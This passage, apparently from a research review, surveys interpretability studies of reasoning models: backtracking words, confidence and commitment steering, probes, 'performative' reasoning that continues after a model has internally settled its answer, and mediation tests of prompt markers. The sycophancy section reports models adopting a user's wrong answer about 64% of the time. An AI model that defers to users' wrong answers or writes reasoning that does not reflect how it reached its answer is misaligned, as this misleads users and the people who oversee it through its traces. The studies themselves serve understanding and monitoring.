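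The probability of a backtracking word takes the least computation to measure, because it requires only one more token from the model. The researchers counted seven such words, including "Wait", "But" and "Maybe". One of them immediately followed 52–62% of *mid-trace* proposals (those after which the model kept reasoning), but at most 2% of final ones. The measure therefore misses the 38–48% of mid-trace proposals that the model followed with some other word. It also depends on the task, as the share of mid-trace proposals followed by a backtracking word was about 40% on school maths (GSM8K) and 67–78% on AIME.

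A second language model, the judge, reads the trace and identifies the proposals so they can be counted. On 60 traces that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge found 79% of the proposals in maths and 91% in multiple-choice questions. Its instructions exclude sentences such as "maybe the answer is 5", which could bias a marker experiment. If a hedge in the prompt made the model being tested phrase its proposals more hesitantly, the judge would count fewer of them even if that model reached its answer just as often.

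### How one word can change everything after it

Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for all later ones, so the effect of a small change in one probability can grow. If a model had the same probability p of returning to its work after each proposal, it would make 1/(1 − p) proposals on average. That is 5 when p is 80% and 10 when p is 90%.

A marker can also act entirely through what the model writes. Suppose the hedge raises the chance that the trace opens with a diagnosis other than infarction from 20% to 30%. If the model ends with infarction in 50% of those traces and 90% of the others, the hedge lowers the share of infarction diagnoses from 82% to 78%, even if no later token attends to the word "may" again. To check for a more direct effect, the researcher can paste the same partial trace after both prompts and compare the probability of a backtracking word at the next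 proposal. Because the written reasoning is identical, any difference must come from the prompt. Letting the model write freely after each prompt measures the combined effect, but this takes many samples because traces from the same prompt also diverge.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) measured how much single tokens matter. The method starts from one complete response. At each token t, it substitutes the likely alternatives w, lets the model finish the text several times after each, and records the final answers. Weighting by the probability of each alternative gives the *outcome distribution*:

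o(t) = Σ p(w) × (share of each final answer after w).

In GPT-3.5, some single tokens made the model switch suddenly from low to high confidence in a final answer. Analysing one response with this method takes millions of tokens.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, applied it to Llama 3.2 3B. In their main example, selling a book for 27.50 brings a 10% profit, and the question is how much selling it for 25.75 would gain or lose. The model correctly calculated that the book had cost 25.00, so the correct answer was a 3% profit. Then it wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss". At the word "loss", the outcome distribution shifted sharply from "3% profit" to "3% loss", which became the model's answer.

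The researchers also tried to steer the model back, using as their direction the difference in mean activation between 500 traces that ended in the desired answer and 500 that ended in another. Steering towards "3% profit" often worked before the word "loss" and almost never after it. Across the tokens of this response, steering success had a correlation of 0.57 with the probability of "3% profit" without steering, both on logarithmic scales. Zur and colleagues conclude that models are easiest to steer while they are uncertain. But the probability of one answer doesn't measure uncertainty directly, since it would also be high if the model were already sure of a 3% profit. The steering tests cover only four examples because resampling takes so much compute. If the pattern holds more widely, a marker in the prompt has a better chance of changing the answer than one that appears after the model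 has settled.

Zur and colleagues then asked whether the activations carry information about the answers the model might still reach. For ten maths questions, they trained linear probes to predict the outcome distribution from the activation at each token. The loss, which is zero for a perfect prediction, was 0.11 at layer 8. A probe on the activations of another model, Gemma 2 2B, given the same text, had a loss of 0.19, and always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85. Most of the information is therefore available to any model given the trace. Llama's own activations add some more, although Llama may just follow the maths better than the smaller Gemma. The test tokens came from the same traces as the training tokens, so these results don't show that a probe would work on a new question.

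*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) likewise found that activations partway through the reasoning predict how likely later behaviours are. The features that carry this information differ from the ones researchers usually steer, so a direction that predicts a behaviour may not be a good one for changing that behaviour.

### Steering confidence at an answer proposal

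Cheng and colleagues hypothesized that a reasoning model stops once it is confident enough, and they tested this with two directions. They asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, and the *confidence direction* separates high ratings from low ones. The *commitment direction* separates final proposals from those in the middle of the reasoning trace. They added each direction at the last token of new proposals and measured the change in the probability of a backtracking word. They also added each direction at the end of the confidence question and measured the change in the rating.

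The table shows the difference between steering up and steering down:

| Model | Backtracking probability, confidence direction | Backtracking probability, commitment direction | Rating, confidence direction | Rating, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 58.5 points | 55.6 points | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 | 64.5 points | 64.1 points | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1 Distill | 74.4 points | 81.4 points | 6.1 | 0.6 |

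The confidence direction controls backtracking about as well as the commitment direction, which was built for that purpose, but the commitment direction hardly changes the ratings. This may be because the commitment direction acts mainly on the next word, which would affect backtracking but not a rating. At its low end it favours "However" and "But", and at its high end the start of the tag that closes the reasoning trace. Olmo's confidence direction favours words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. The effects of steering at different layers fit this explanation, since the confidence direction affects backtracking most in the middle layers, while the commitment direction remains effective up to the last ones.

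Confidence tends to rise during a trace, so the confidence direction might only separate late proposals from early ones. When the researchers matched the two groups by position, the new direction kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. The effect depends on which benchmark the direction comes from. The researchers tested five directions for each model, one per benchmark, and the table shows only the one that did best on the test proposals. Olmo's confidence direction from GPQA changed the backtracking probability by only 24 points. The researchers also used a very large dose, equal to the average length of an activation, whereas Kumaran and colleagues used 6% and 15%.

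The confidence and commitment directions are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.03 around the best layers. Confidence directions from different benchmarks had cosines of at least 0.85 with each other, so noise in the confidence direction can't explain the low cosine. The choice of token might explain it, because the researchers calculated the confidence direction at the end of the confidence question and the commitment direction at the end of the proposal.

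### Written confidence against internal confidence

The same study compares steering with changing the words in the trace. In the first half of the experiment, the researchers selected mid-trace proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word. They either replaced each proposal with a confident sentence, such as "Therefore, my final answer is X", or added that sentence after it. As a control, they did the same with the neutral sentence "So the answer is X". To steer the model, they left the text unchanged and added the confidence direction at the last token of the original proposal. They recorded the probability of a backtracking word and whether the model ended its reasoning within 128 tokens.

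Without any change, 3–11% of the traces ended that soon, and the probability of a backtracking word was 83–86%. Each cell shows the change in traces that ended, then the change in backtracking probability, both in percentage points:

| Change at a mid-trace proposal | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | R1 Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with neutral sentence | +1.6 / −0.9 | +2.9 / +0.4 | +1.8 / +6.5 |
| Replace with confident sentence | +3.0 / +1.0 | +6.6 / +0.9 | +15.2 / −6.2 |
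| Add neutral sentence | +6.2 / +6.3 | +18.2 / −3.4 | +23.8 / −10.8 |
| Add confident sentence | +15.9 / −2.7 | +27.3 / −13.9 | +44.2 / −31.0 |
| Steer, half dose | +8.2 / −27.2 | +11.8 / −41.3 | +21.9 / −46.3 |
| Steer, full dose | +10.5 / −47.9 | +15.6 / −70.3 | +26.2 / −70.8 |

Adding a confident sentence ended the reasoning more often than steering did in all three models. However, the neutral sentence alone produced 39% to 67% of that effect, probably because models tend to repeat an answer when they are about to stop. The confident wording added 9.7, 9.1 and 20.4 points, less than steering at full dose. Steering had no control of its own, such as a random direction, so some of its effect may also come from something other than confidence.

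In all three models, replacing the proposal had a much smaller effect than adding a sentence. This may be because the definition of a proposal excludes hedged guesses, so the original sentences were already fairly confident and replacing them with confident ones changed less. The confident sentences also signal that the work is over, through the words "my final answer". The results are averaged over three confident sentences, so we can't tell how much the word "final" contributed.

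Steering affected the next word much more than it affected whether the reasoning ended soon. In Qwen3, the full dose cut the probability of a backtracking word from 83% to about 13%, but the share of traces that ended soon rose only from 7% to 22%. Most of the time, the model kept reasoning without writing "Wait". In Olmo, adding a confident sentence barely lowered the probability of a backtracking word, but the share of traces that ended soon rose from 3.5% to about 19%. The same interventions can therefore rank in opposite orders on the two measures, and an experiment that recorded only the next word would greatly overstate the effect of steering on the reasoning.

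The other half of the experiment is closer to hedging in a prompt. The researchers took final proposals, after which the model had stopped almost at once, and used three hedged sentences: "Perhaps the answer is X", a version with "may be", and one that opens with "I am not confident". This time they allowed 256 tokens for the reasoning to end. Without any change, the reasoning ended within that limit in 92–98% of cases, and the probability of a backtracking word was 5–14%.

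| Change at a final proposal | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 | R1 Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace with hedged sentence | −18.4 / +30.3 | −15.8 / +31.6 | −16.7 / +32.5 |
| Add hedged sentence | −19.0 / +36.4 | −4.6 / +11.9 | −3.7 / +16.0 |
| Steer towards doubt, half dose | −12.6 / +22.8 | −17.1 / +30.9 | −13.4 / +29.5 |

A written hedge clearly affects what follows. When a hedge replaced the final proposal, about one in six traces that would have ended kept going. In Qwen3, the hedge lowered the share of traces that ended on time by 15.8 points, while a neutral replacement lowered it by 3.1, so about 12.7 points are due to the hedge. At least three quarters of the traces still ended on time.

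Adding the hedge after the original sentence had little effect on whether Qwen3 and R1 Distill stopped. Repeating an answer makes the model more likely to stop and hedging it makes stopping less likely, so the two effects may have partly cancelled out. In R1 Distill, adding the neutral sentence led to a 5.1-point increase in the share of traces that ended. Compared with the neutral sentence, the hedged wording made a difference of 8.8 points, more than the table suggests.

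At full dose, steering kept more traces going than either written hedge in all three models. In Qwen3, it lowered the share of traces that ended by 27.8 points. Cheng and colleagues conclude that internal confidence is the more reliable way to control backtracking. Their conclusion holds for the next word and for reopening a finished trace, but the comparison depends on the dose. At half dose, the hedged replacement kept more traces going than steering did in Olmo and R1 Distill. No common unit exists for matching a hedged sentence to a particular dose.

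The experiment is also limited as evidence about markers because it records whether the model continues, but not whether it then changes its answer. In addition, its hedges differ from the doctor's "may". They express doubt about the model's own answer, in the model's voice, just before it would stop. The "may" expresses another person's doubt about one piece of evidence, and the model reads it before it starts reasoning.

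### Steering the rest of the trace

The researchers next steered every token the model wrote after a proposal to see the effect on whole traces. The table shows the results after mid-trace proposals at the best dose in each direction, though the accuracy figures also include final proposals.

| Model | Steering | Further proposals | Further tokens | Accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | More confident | −6.2 | −1,906 | −0.6 |
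| Qwen3 | More confident | −2.0 | −618 | −0.6 |
| R1 Distill | More confident | −4.4 | −1,446 | 0.0 |
| Olmo 3 | Less confident | +6.0 | +3,472 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3 | Less confident | +4.9 | +2,183 | −0.7 |
| R1 Distill | Less confident | +3.3 | +1,877 | −1.2 |

On average, steering towards confidence removed 4.18 proposals and about 1,300 tokens, and steering towards doubt added 4.75 proposals and about 2,500 tokens. The steering strengths were between 10% and 75% of an activation's length, and the researchers chose them from results on the same test proposals. At strengths they did not choose, steering Qwen3 towards doubt at 50% added almost 20,000 tokens and cut accuracy by 41 points, and steering it towards confidence at 75% made its traces longer instead of shorter.

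The small changes in accuracy combine gains and losses. Cheng and colleagues looked at wrong proposals on questions where the model had proposed the right answer in at least one trace. Olmo went on to correct 16% of them without steering, 11% when steered toward more confidence and 18% when steered toward less. For right proposals on questions that the model sometimes got wrong, Olmo switched to a wrong answer in 7% of cases without steering, 4% with more confidence and 9% with less. So more confidence made Olmo more likely to keep its current answer, whether it was right or wrong. R1 Distill showed a similar pattern, while Qwen3 hardly changed.

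In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance where the proposals will come, so the researchers also steered from the first token, at a dose of 10%. This shortened traces by 8% in Qwen3, 15% in Olmo and 20% in R1 Distill. Olmo's accuracy on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, but that is a difference of six answers out of 120, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 2.5. The evidence that Olmo got worse is stronger across all five benchmarks, where it lost 2.3 points on average (interval 0.5 to 4.3).

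Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering cut Olmo's average loss to 0.7 points but roughly halved the reduction in length. Cheng and colleagues suggest that early confidence makes the model skip necessary checks. The delay also left most school maths traces unsteered, because they are much shorter than 5,000 tokens.

Steering also changed the uncertainty words that the models wrote. In one AIME trace, Olmo had written that it thought the answer was 107, "But since this is an Olympiad problem, maybe the answer is smaller." When steered toward more confidence, it wrote "So I'll go with 107" and stopped. The researchers give a few such examples but don't count how often the wording changes. The examples suggest that the model's internal state partly determines the uncertainty markers in a trace. The experiment with hedged sentences shows that these markers, once written, are also input for what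 follows. A correlation between hedges in a trace and later backtracking can't separate these two effects.

### Directions that steer but don't track

If models normally use the confidence direction to decide when to stop, activations at final proposals should lie further along it than those at mid-trace proposals. Without steering, the rank correlation between an activation's position along the direction and stopping was 0.49 in Olmo and 0.64 in Qwen3, where the highest possible value was 0.87. The correlation was zero in R1 Distill, although steering worked well in that model. Position correlated with the probability of a backtracking word in all three models (−0.46 in R1 Distill).

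Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, because Olmo and Qwen3 went through it and R1 Distill did not, but three models are too few to tell. Confidence can't be the only reason for stopping, since some traces end in resignation. These traces close with a remark about how much time has been spent, followed by the current answer, given without apparent confidence.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a similar gap in a smaller model, also distilled from DeepSeek R1. They compared it with its base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran both models on the same 300 reasoning traces and calculated a difference in means for each, using tokens about 8 to 13 positions before backtracking began, usually at the start of the previous sentence.

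The direction from the base model made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as the reasoning model's own direction did. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Neither made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning connected an existing representation to a new behaviour. The direction didn't directly favour words such as "wait" in the output, so it does more than promote those words.

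The direction may represent uncertainty, but the study doesn't test it against the model's stated confidence or accuracy. Activations lay along the direction throughout the text, including where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. The researchers therefore suspect that the direction is one of several signals that lead to backtracking. Random noise also made the model write "wait" somewhat more often, though much less than the direction did, so experiments that count such words need to control for the effect of disturbing the model in general.

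### When more reasoning no longer changes the answer

A hedge can add checking without changing the answer if the model had effectively settled on the answer beforehand. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested how early this happens in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They cut each trace at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

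- A probe predicted it from the activations.
- The model itself had to answer immediately, without reasoning further.
- Another language model read the text so far and reported an answer only if the trace had already indicated one.

Ordinary linear probes on a single token performed close to chance. The probes that worked used a learned weighted average of activations across all tokens so far. Information about the coming answer is therefore not always present at the token a researcher chooses.

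On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the text indicated an answer. In one case, the probe gave R1's eventual answer over 90% from the first step, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The researchers call such reasoning *performative*. On GPQA Diamond, which has harder science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For R1, the probe's accuracy and the reader's rose at almost the same rate, with a difference of 0.01 compared with 0.42 on MMLU-Redux. The contrast between the benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, with a difference of 0.23 on GPQA Diamond and 0.44 on MMLU-Redux.

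Stopping early shows how much of the reasoning was needed to reach the answer. When the researchers stopped R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. So even on hard questions, much of the later text made little difference to the result. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that Olmo nearly always kept its first proposed answer on AIME. In both cases, the reasoning that leads up to the answer can still be essential.

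A researcher who wants to see a marker change answers should therefore choose questions that a model can't answer at the start. On easy questions, the marker may only change how much the model writes.

Words such as "wait" still carry some information. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout. These traces contained 2.0 reconsiderations, sudden realisations or backtracks per 100 steps, while the others contained 4.5. The abstract's claim that such turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief is stronger than this twofold difference supports. Questions on which the probe stays confident are probably also easier, so the difference could reflect difficulty.

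The timing is less clear. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction, but this didn't hold on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, words like "wait" tended to come before the shift instead. The results also depended on the length of the window and how large a shift had to be to count. So a "wait" is weak evidence that the model's confidence has just changed.

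### Uncertainty from the first token to the last

A hedge in the prompt might make a model uncertain only in its opening sentences, or all the way to its answer. Averaging uncertainty over the whole reasoning trace would hide the difference. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the model's internal uncertainty as a curve over the trace. It covers five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, tested on school maths (GSM8K) and small logic problems (ProntoQA).

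They calculated three quantities at each token. One is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Another is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the token that the model chose. It is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. The third estimates how much p would vary if the model's weights were slightly different:

U = ‖∇p‖²,

the squared length of the gradient of p with respect to all the weights. The researchers also calculated each quantity for the eventual final answer, which gives six curves per trace. They summarised every curve by its average early, in the middle and late, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line.

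A simple classifier used these 30 numbers to predict whether the answer was right. On school maths, its AUROC was between 73% and 81%, depending on the model. On the logic problems, it ranged from 52%, close to guessing, to 80%. With only the first 300 tokens, the classifier still reached up to 80% on school maths, but a short solution may not be much longer than that. The paper doesn't describe a comparison among traces of similar length. In Braun and colleagues' tests, several uncertainty scores performed worse when compared that way.

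For most of the measures, uncertainty was higher and fell less steeply in traces that led to wrong answers. But the gradient measure for the final answer was lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Grünefeld and colleagues read this as a sign that wrong answers tend to be closer to the training data than right answers. If so, a model can be uncertain throughout its reasoning and still give an answer close to its training data. A marker experiment that measured uncertainty only at the final answer could then miss the earlier uncertainty.

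In one of their examples, the uncertainty curve peaks where the model chooses between two calculations. Qwen3 0.6B was asked how much more likely one result of rolling a die was than another. The probabilities were 50% and 25%, and its reasoning included both their difference and their ratio. In the trace where it chose the ratio and gave the wrong answer, 200% instead of 25%, uncertainty at the sentence making that choice rose to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding 200 tokens. The curve also had other peaks, including some at headings and at the start of the trace, so a peak alone doesn't identify an error. Resampling from the sentence where the model chose the ratio, as in the forking-paths method, would show whether that choice determined the answer.

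## Testing whether a written marker acts through the internal state

Suppose a hedge in the prompt makes a model backtrack more, a probe detects the hedge in the activations, and steering along the probe's direction also makes the model backtrack more. All three findings can hold even if the hedge doesn't work through that direction. For example, the hedge might lead the model to name more diagnoses through word associations from training, which would give it more to check. The probe would still detect the hedge, and a strong push along its direction could cause backtracking through a different mechanism.

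To connect the three findings, a researcher has to leave the hedge in the prompt but stop it from changing the activations along the direction. If backtracking then returns to the level seen with the plain prompt, the hedge was acting through that direction.

### Swapping one component

The test is a form of mediation analysis. Kumaran and colleagues used regressions to estimate how much of steering's effect on abstention passed through an intermediate step (the *mediator*). A researcher can also set the mediator's value directly by changing the activations. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) notes that researchers who study model internals also call this approach activation patching.

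Here the mediator is a single number, the component v·h of the activation h along a direction v of length 1. The researcher runs both prompts, records the component in each, and runs the hedged prompt again with

h′ = h(hedged) + [v·h(plain) − v·h(hedged)] v.

In the invented ECG example, the plain activation was (2, 1), with a component of 1.58, and the hedged one was (2, 4), with a component of 4.43. The swap turns (2, 4) into (1.1, 1.3), which has the plain component of 1.58 but otherwise still differs from the plain activation. The reverse swap turns the plain activation into (2.9, 3.7), which has the hedged component. Steering requires the researcher to choose a dose, but in a swap the other prompt determines it.

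Here are invented results for the probability of backtracking after an answer proposal:

| Prompt | Component along the direction | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Its own | 0.40 |
| Hedged | Its own | 0.55 |
| Hedged | From the plain run | 0.43 |
| Plain | From the hedged run | 0.50 |
| Hedged | Its own, but with a random component from the plain run | 0.54 |

The hedge raises backtracking by 0.15, and replacing the component removes 0.12 of that. The *mediated share* is

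(0.55 − 0.43) / (0.55 − 0.40) = 80%.

The reverse swap adds 0.10 to the plain run, a share of 0.10/0.15 = 67%. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses the term *natural indirect effect* for what such swaps measure. Replacing a random component removes only 0.01, or 7%.

As with steering, a random direction can be too weak a control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two activations typically differ along a random direction by about 1/64 of the distance between them, so swapping that component hardly changes the activation. A stricter control moves the activation along the random direction by the same distance as the real swap moved it.

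### What different shares mean

A low share may mean that the marker acts by another route, or that the researcher estimated the direction poorly or swapped at the wrong token. Attention in later layers may also restore the component from the marker, in which case the researcher has to repeat the swap at several layers.

The marker's effect may also be too complex for one direction to capture. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, studied a similar problem using prompts that ask different questions about the same text, such as its topic or the emotion it expresses. At one layer, they replaced the last-token activation under the first prompt with an estimate of what it would have been under the second. The simplest estimate added the same vector to every activation, which moved the model's answers part of the way towards those it gives under the second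 prompt. Estimates that could also rotate, stretch and mix the dimensions came closer. A hedge changes a prompt less than a new question does, so a single vector might capture more of its effect, but nobody has measured this.

The share exceeds 100% when the swap lowers backtracking by more than the hedge raised it. If backtracking in the example fell to 0.37, the share would be 0.18/0.15 = 120%. The hedge might raise backtracking by 0.18 through the direction and lower it by 0.03 through another route, for example by making the model's first proposal more cautious. The swap might also have damaged the model in a way that reduces backtracking, which a control of the same size should reveal. With a small sample, the excess could also be noise.

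The two swaps can also give very different shares. Suppose the model backtracks more only if two signals are present: doubt along the direction and a second plausible diagnosis elsewhere in the activations. Removing the doubt then removes the whole effect, but adding it to the plain run does nothing. If either signal is enough on its own, adding the doubt produces the whole effect and removing it does nothing. The two shares average 50% in both cases, so it is better to report them separately.

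These shares are unreliable when the marker has little effect, because the effect is their denominator. If each rate in the example came from 1,000 independent proposals, the 95% margin of error on the 80% share would be about 26 points. If the hedge raised backtracking by 0.01 instead of 0.15, the margin would be several hundred points. The researcher therefore has to find a marker that clearly changes behaviour before running the test.

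### A full test on the authority of a claim

No published study appears to have run this test on a bare hedge, or on any marker's effect on a reasoning trace. In the closest study, *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) varied the wording of the prompt. They gave the model a false claim about the colour of something familiar, then asked what colour it was. One version stated that "The grass is definitely purple", and the other presented the same claim as an unverified rumor. They tested whether the model would answer "purple", as in the prompt, or "green", as it had learned in training.

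They calculated the direction from other prompts, in which the claim was true. On those prompts, the model gives the same answer whether or not it relies on the claim, so the direction is unlikely to represent a choice between the prompt and what the model has learned. They then swapped the component along this direction between matched prompts with false claims, at the last token in eight layers, and measured how often the model followed the prompt.

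Their main figure adds the effects of the two swaps, so its maximum is 200%. Halving it gives the average mediated share:

| Model | Effects of both swaps added | Average mediated share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 68% | 34% |
| Llama | 56% | 28% |
| OLMo | 30% | 15% |

The abstract gives 30–68% as the share of the authority effect that the swaps reproduce, which makes the direction seem twice as important as it is. Still, random directions had almost no effect, and in Qwen the authority direction did better than directions matched to the natural variation in the activations. Part of the authority effect seems to pass through this direction, but most of it remains after the swap.

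Steering alone would have suggested that the direction has a much larger role. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding four times the direction at one layer raised the share of answers that followed a rumor from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the direction lowered the share that followed a definite claim from 90% to 6%. The amounts added and subtracted were several times the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, so the results show what the direction can do at that strength, but not how much of the written marker's effect normally passes through it.

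Shih and colleagues also swapped more than one direction at a time, taking the extra directions from prompts with false claims. On new questions, the average mediated share rose from 33% with one direction to 69% with two and 84% with four. But when they shuffled the authority labels before finding the directions, two directions mediated at least as large a share as the original two in all 99 attempts, and four matched or exceeded the original four in 66 of 99. The extra directions therefore affect the answer without being specific to authority. They may represent which answer the model is about to give, since the activations come from the token just before it. A marker study that swaps more and more of the activation would have the same problem, because the swap could bring the mediated share close to 100% by copying the answer.

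The direction also worked poorly on a new topic. On questions about what objects are made of, the direction calculated from the colour questions had a combined effect of 8.5%, compared with 57% for one calculated from the new topic. A researcher who finds a hedge direction in ECG reports and tests it on contracts could therefore get a low share even if hedges act through the internal state in both.

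In Qwen, replacing the first-person hedge "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" changed how often the model followed the prompt by about one percentage point, so there was almost no effect for the internal state to mediate. The larger effect came from prompts that differed in more than certainty, since "unverified rumor" also describes the source of the claim. Comparing "The grass is possibly purple" with "The grass is certainly purple" would show how much certainty contributes by itself.

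### Opinions that come with an answer

Two studies of sycophancy cover other parts of the test, but in both, the user states a wrong answer. Tran's results on trivia suggest that the stated answer can matter much more than the stance, so neither study isolates the effect of a hedge on its own.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with and without a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". When the opinion was included, the models chose the user's wrong answer 64% of the time on average. The researchers then patched whole activations between the two runs in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Patching activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it reduced Llama's agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse patch raised its agreement on questions without the opinion to 47%.

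The patches show that the opinion changes Llama's activations in a way that affects the answer, but they reveal little about how. The researchers patched Llama's last layer, layer 32, which leads directly to the output. Any effect of the opinion has to pass through that layer, whether it came from the user's confidence, the letter B or something else. According to the study's analysis, Llama's preference turned towards the user's answer at about layer 19, so swapping a single component there would be a much stronger test.

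The study also varied how expert the user claimed to be. Agreement differed between beginners and experts by at most 4.4 points in any model, and the average activations for the three levels of expertise were close together. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't encode expertise, but the activation evidence comes from layer 32, and some of it from a two-dimensional projection that could miss a smaller difference. Shih and colleagues found that a source's credibility did affect Qwen and Llama. The two results may be compatible, since a user who claims expertise differs from a source that the prompt describes as credible.

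In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) examined when agreement develops during reasoning. Four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters answered science questions after a conversation in which the user described a personal stake and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko cut each reasoning trace before and after every sentence and had the model finish it 20 times from each point. A sentence counted as a *sycophantic anchor* if the share of correct answers was at least 50 percentage points lower after it than before it.

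Linear probes predicted agreement with a balanced accuracy of 55–68% at the last token of the prompt and 73–78% at the anchors, an improvement of 8 to 18 points depending on the model. Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up during reasoning and that the prompt doesn't determine it. The figures support a gradual build-up, but 68% is well above chance, so the activation at the last prompt token probably carries some information about agreement. The models also sampled their words at random, so the same prompt could lead to different answers, and even a perfect probe at the last prompt token couldn't have predicted every one.

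The text of the trace accounts for part of what the probes detect. With a looser definition of an anchor, a classifier that used only word frequencies did 9 points better than the probe in Falcon-H1R and about as well in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the Llama model, the probe did 15 points better, which suggests that its activations contain information that word frequencies don't capture. Duszenko didn't change any activations, so the study doesn't show that the models use what the probes find.

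These results affect the choice of where to swap. A probe may easily detect a hedge at the end of the prompt even though the hedge only affects the reasoning later. By then, part of its effect may come through text the model has written in the trace, such as "the ECG doesn't settle this". Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues wrote hedged sentences into traces and found that such text can keep a model reasoning.

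The written trace can therefore be a mediator too. In the invented example, the researcher could take traces from the plain prompt, cut them at a proposal, and place them after the hedged prompt. If backtracking falls from 0.55 to 0.45, then 0.10 of the hedge's 0.15 effect, or 67%, passed through the text. The remaining 0.05 can't have come from different written reasoning, because the traces are now the same. Since the traces also line up token by token, the researcher can swap the component at the proposal and measure how much of the remainder passes through the direction.

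### Information that the model may not use

A model may not use the information a probe finds, which is an objection to the whole approach. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between what a probe detected and what the model's answers identified, though it studied the model's own assessment of medical risk, not markers. Qwen 2.5 7B read 400 patient cases, of which 144 were hazards that needed attention. Its answers identified 65 of the hazards (45%), while a probe on its activations distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98%.

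The researchers then tried to correct the 79 missed hazards by steering the model along the difference between its mean activations for hazards it had detected and those it had missed. At low strength, this corrected 5 misses but turned 5 of the 65 correct detections into misses, while steering in a random direction corrected 7 misses. At ten times that strength, steering along the difference in means corrected 19 misses and turned 4 correct detections into misses. Another method, which increased the activity of 20 features associated with hazards, changed none of these answers.

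The reported gap of 53 points between the AUROC and the percentage of hazards detected is probably smaller than it appears. A doctor wrote 200 of the cases for the study, and 132 of them were hazards. The other 200 were real patient messages, and only 12 were hazards. A probe that could only distinguish these two groups would already have an AUROC of 83%. Comparing an AUROC with a detection rate is also misleading, because a model could rank every case correctly and still miss half the hazards by flagging only the most obvious ones.

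Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a similar gap with wording in the prompt. People take different risks after a loss on paper than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that separated descriptions of the two kinds of loss, including new descriptions. Steering along it left the median bet unchanged at all five strengths they tried, and the average bet rose slightly whichever way they steered.

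Their data also allowed a preliminary test for mediation. If a framing acts through a direction, behaviour should usually change more in pairs where the framing changes the component along it more. Across all prompts, a higher component went with larger bets, but this relationship almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for the topic and the amount of money. Within matched pairs, the correlation was 0.07 for bets and 0.001 for risk ratings. This is evidence against mediation, although the test would miss an effect of about the same size in every pair.

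The steering result is less conclusive. In a separate test with a similar direction, the researchers asked the model whether each outcome was settled. Steering strongly towards "settled" raised the share of "settled" answers only from 14% to 20%. If steering barely changes the model's direct answers about whether an outcome is settled, its failure to change the model's bets doesn't show that the model ignores this property.

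A mediation test can answer this objection because it checks whether the model uses a component as well as whether the component can be read. If the model doesn't use the component, replacing it should leave the marker's effect intact. Shih and colleagues found something close to this with questions about countries and American states. A direction from one topic identified authority in the other with an AUROC of at least 99.5%, yet intervening along it at the best single layer changed the model's choices by at most 4 percentage points, compared with a total authority effect of 45 to 49 points. These figures show that a direction can be almost perfectly readable and still have very little influence when changed at one layer. They don't prove that the model ignores the direction, because intervening at one layer at a time also had less effect on the colour questions.

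### Activations that no prompt produces

The other main objection is that changing an activation can put the model into a state that never occurs naturally, so its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost certainly produces a state that no prompt could. A model can receive only countably many prompts, and each produces one activation at a given token and layer. These activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and steering away from one almost certainly doesn't land on another.

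The proof considers the squared distance between a steered activation and the natural activation from some other prompt. This distance is an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that randomly chosen weights fall in it with probability zero. The proof shows that the distance isn't zero everywhere, so an exact match has probability zero. An earlier result extends this to trained weights. The theorem also covers directions calculated as a difference in means. Even if someone chose a vector that matched another prompt exactly at one token, the activations would almost certainly differ at the next.

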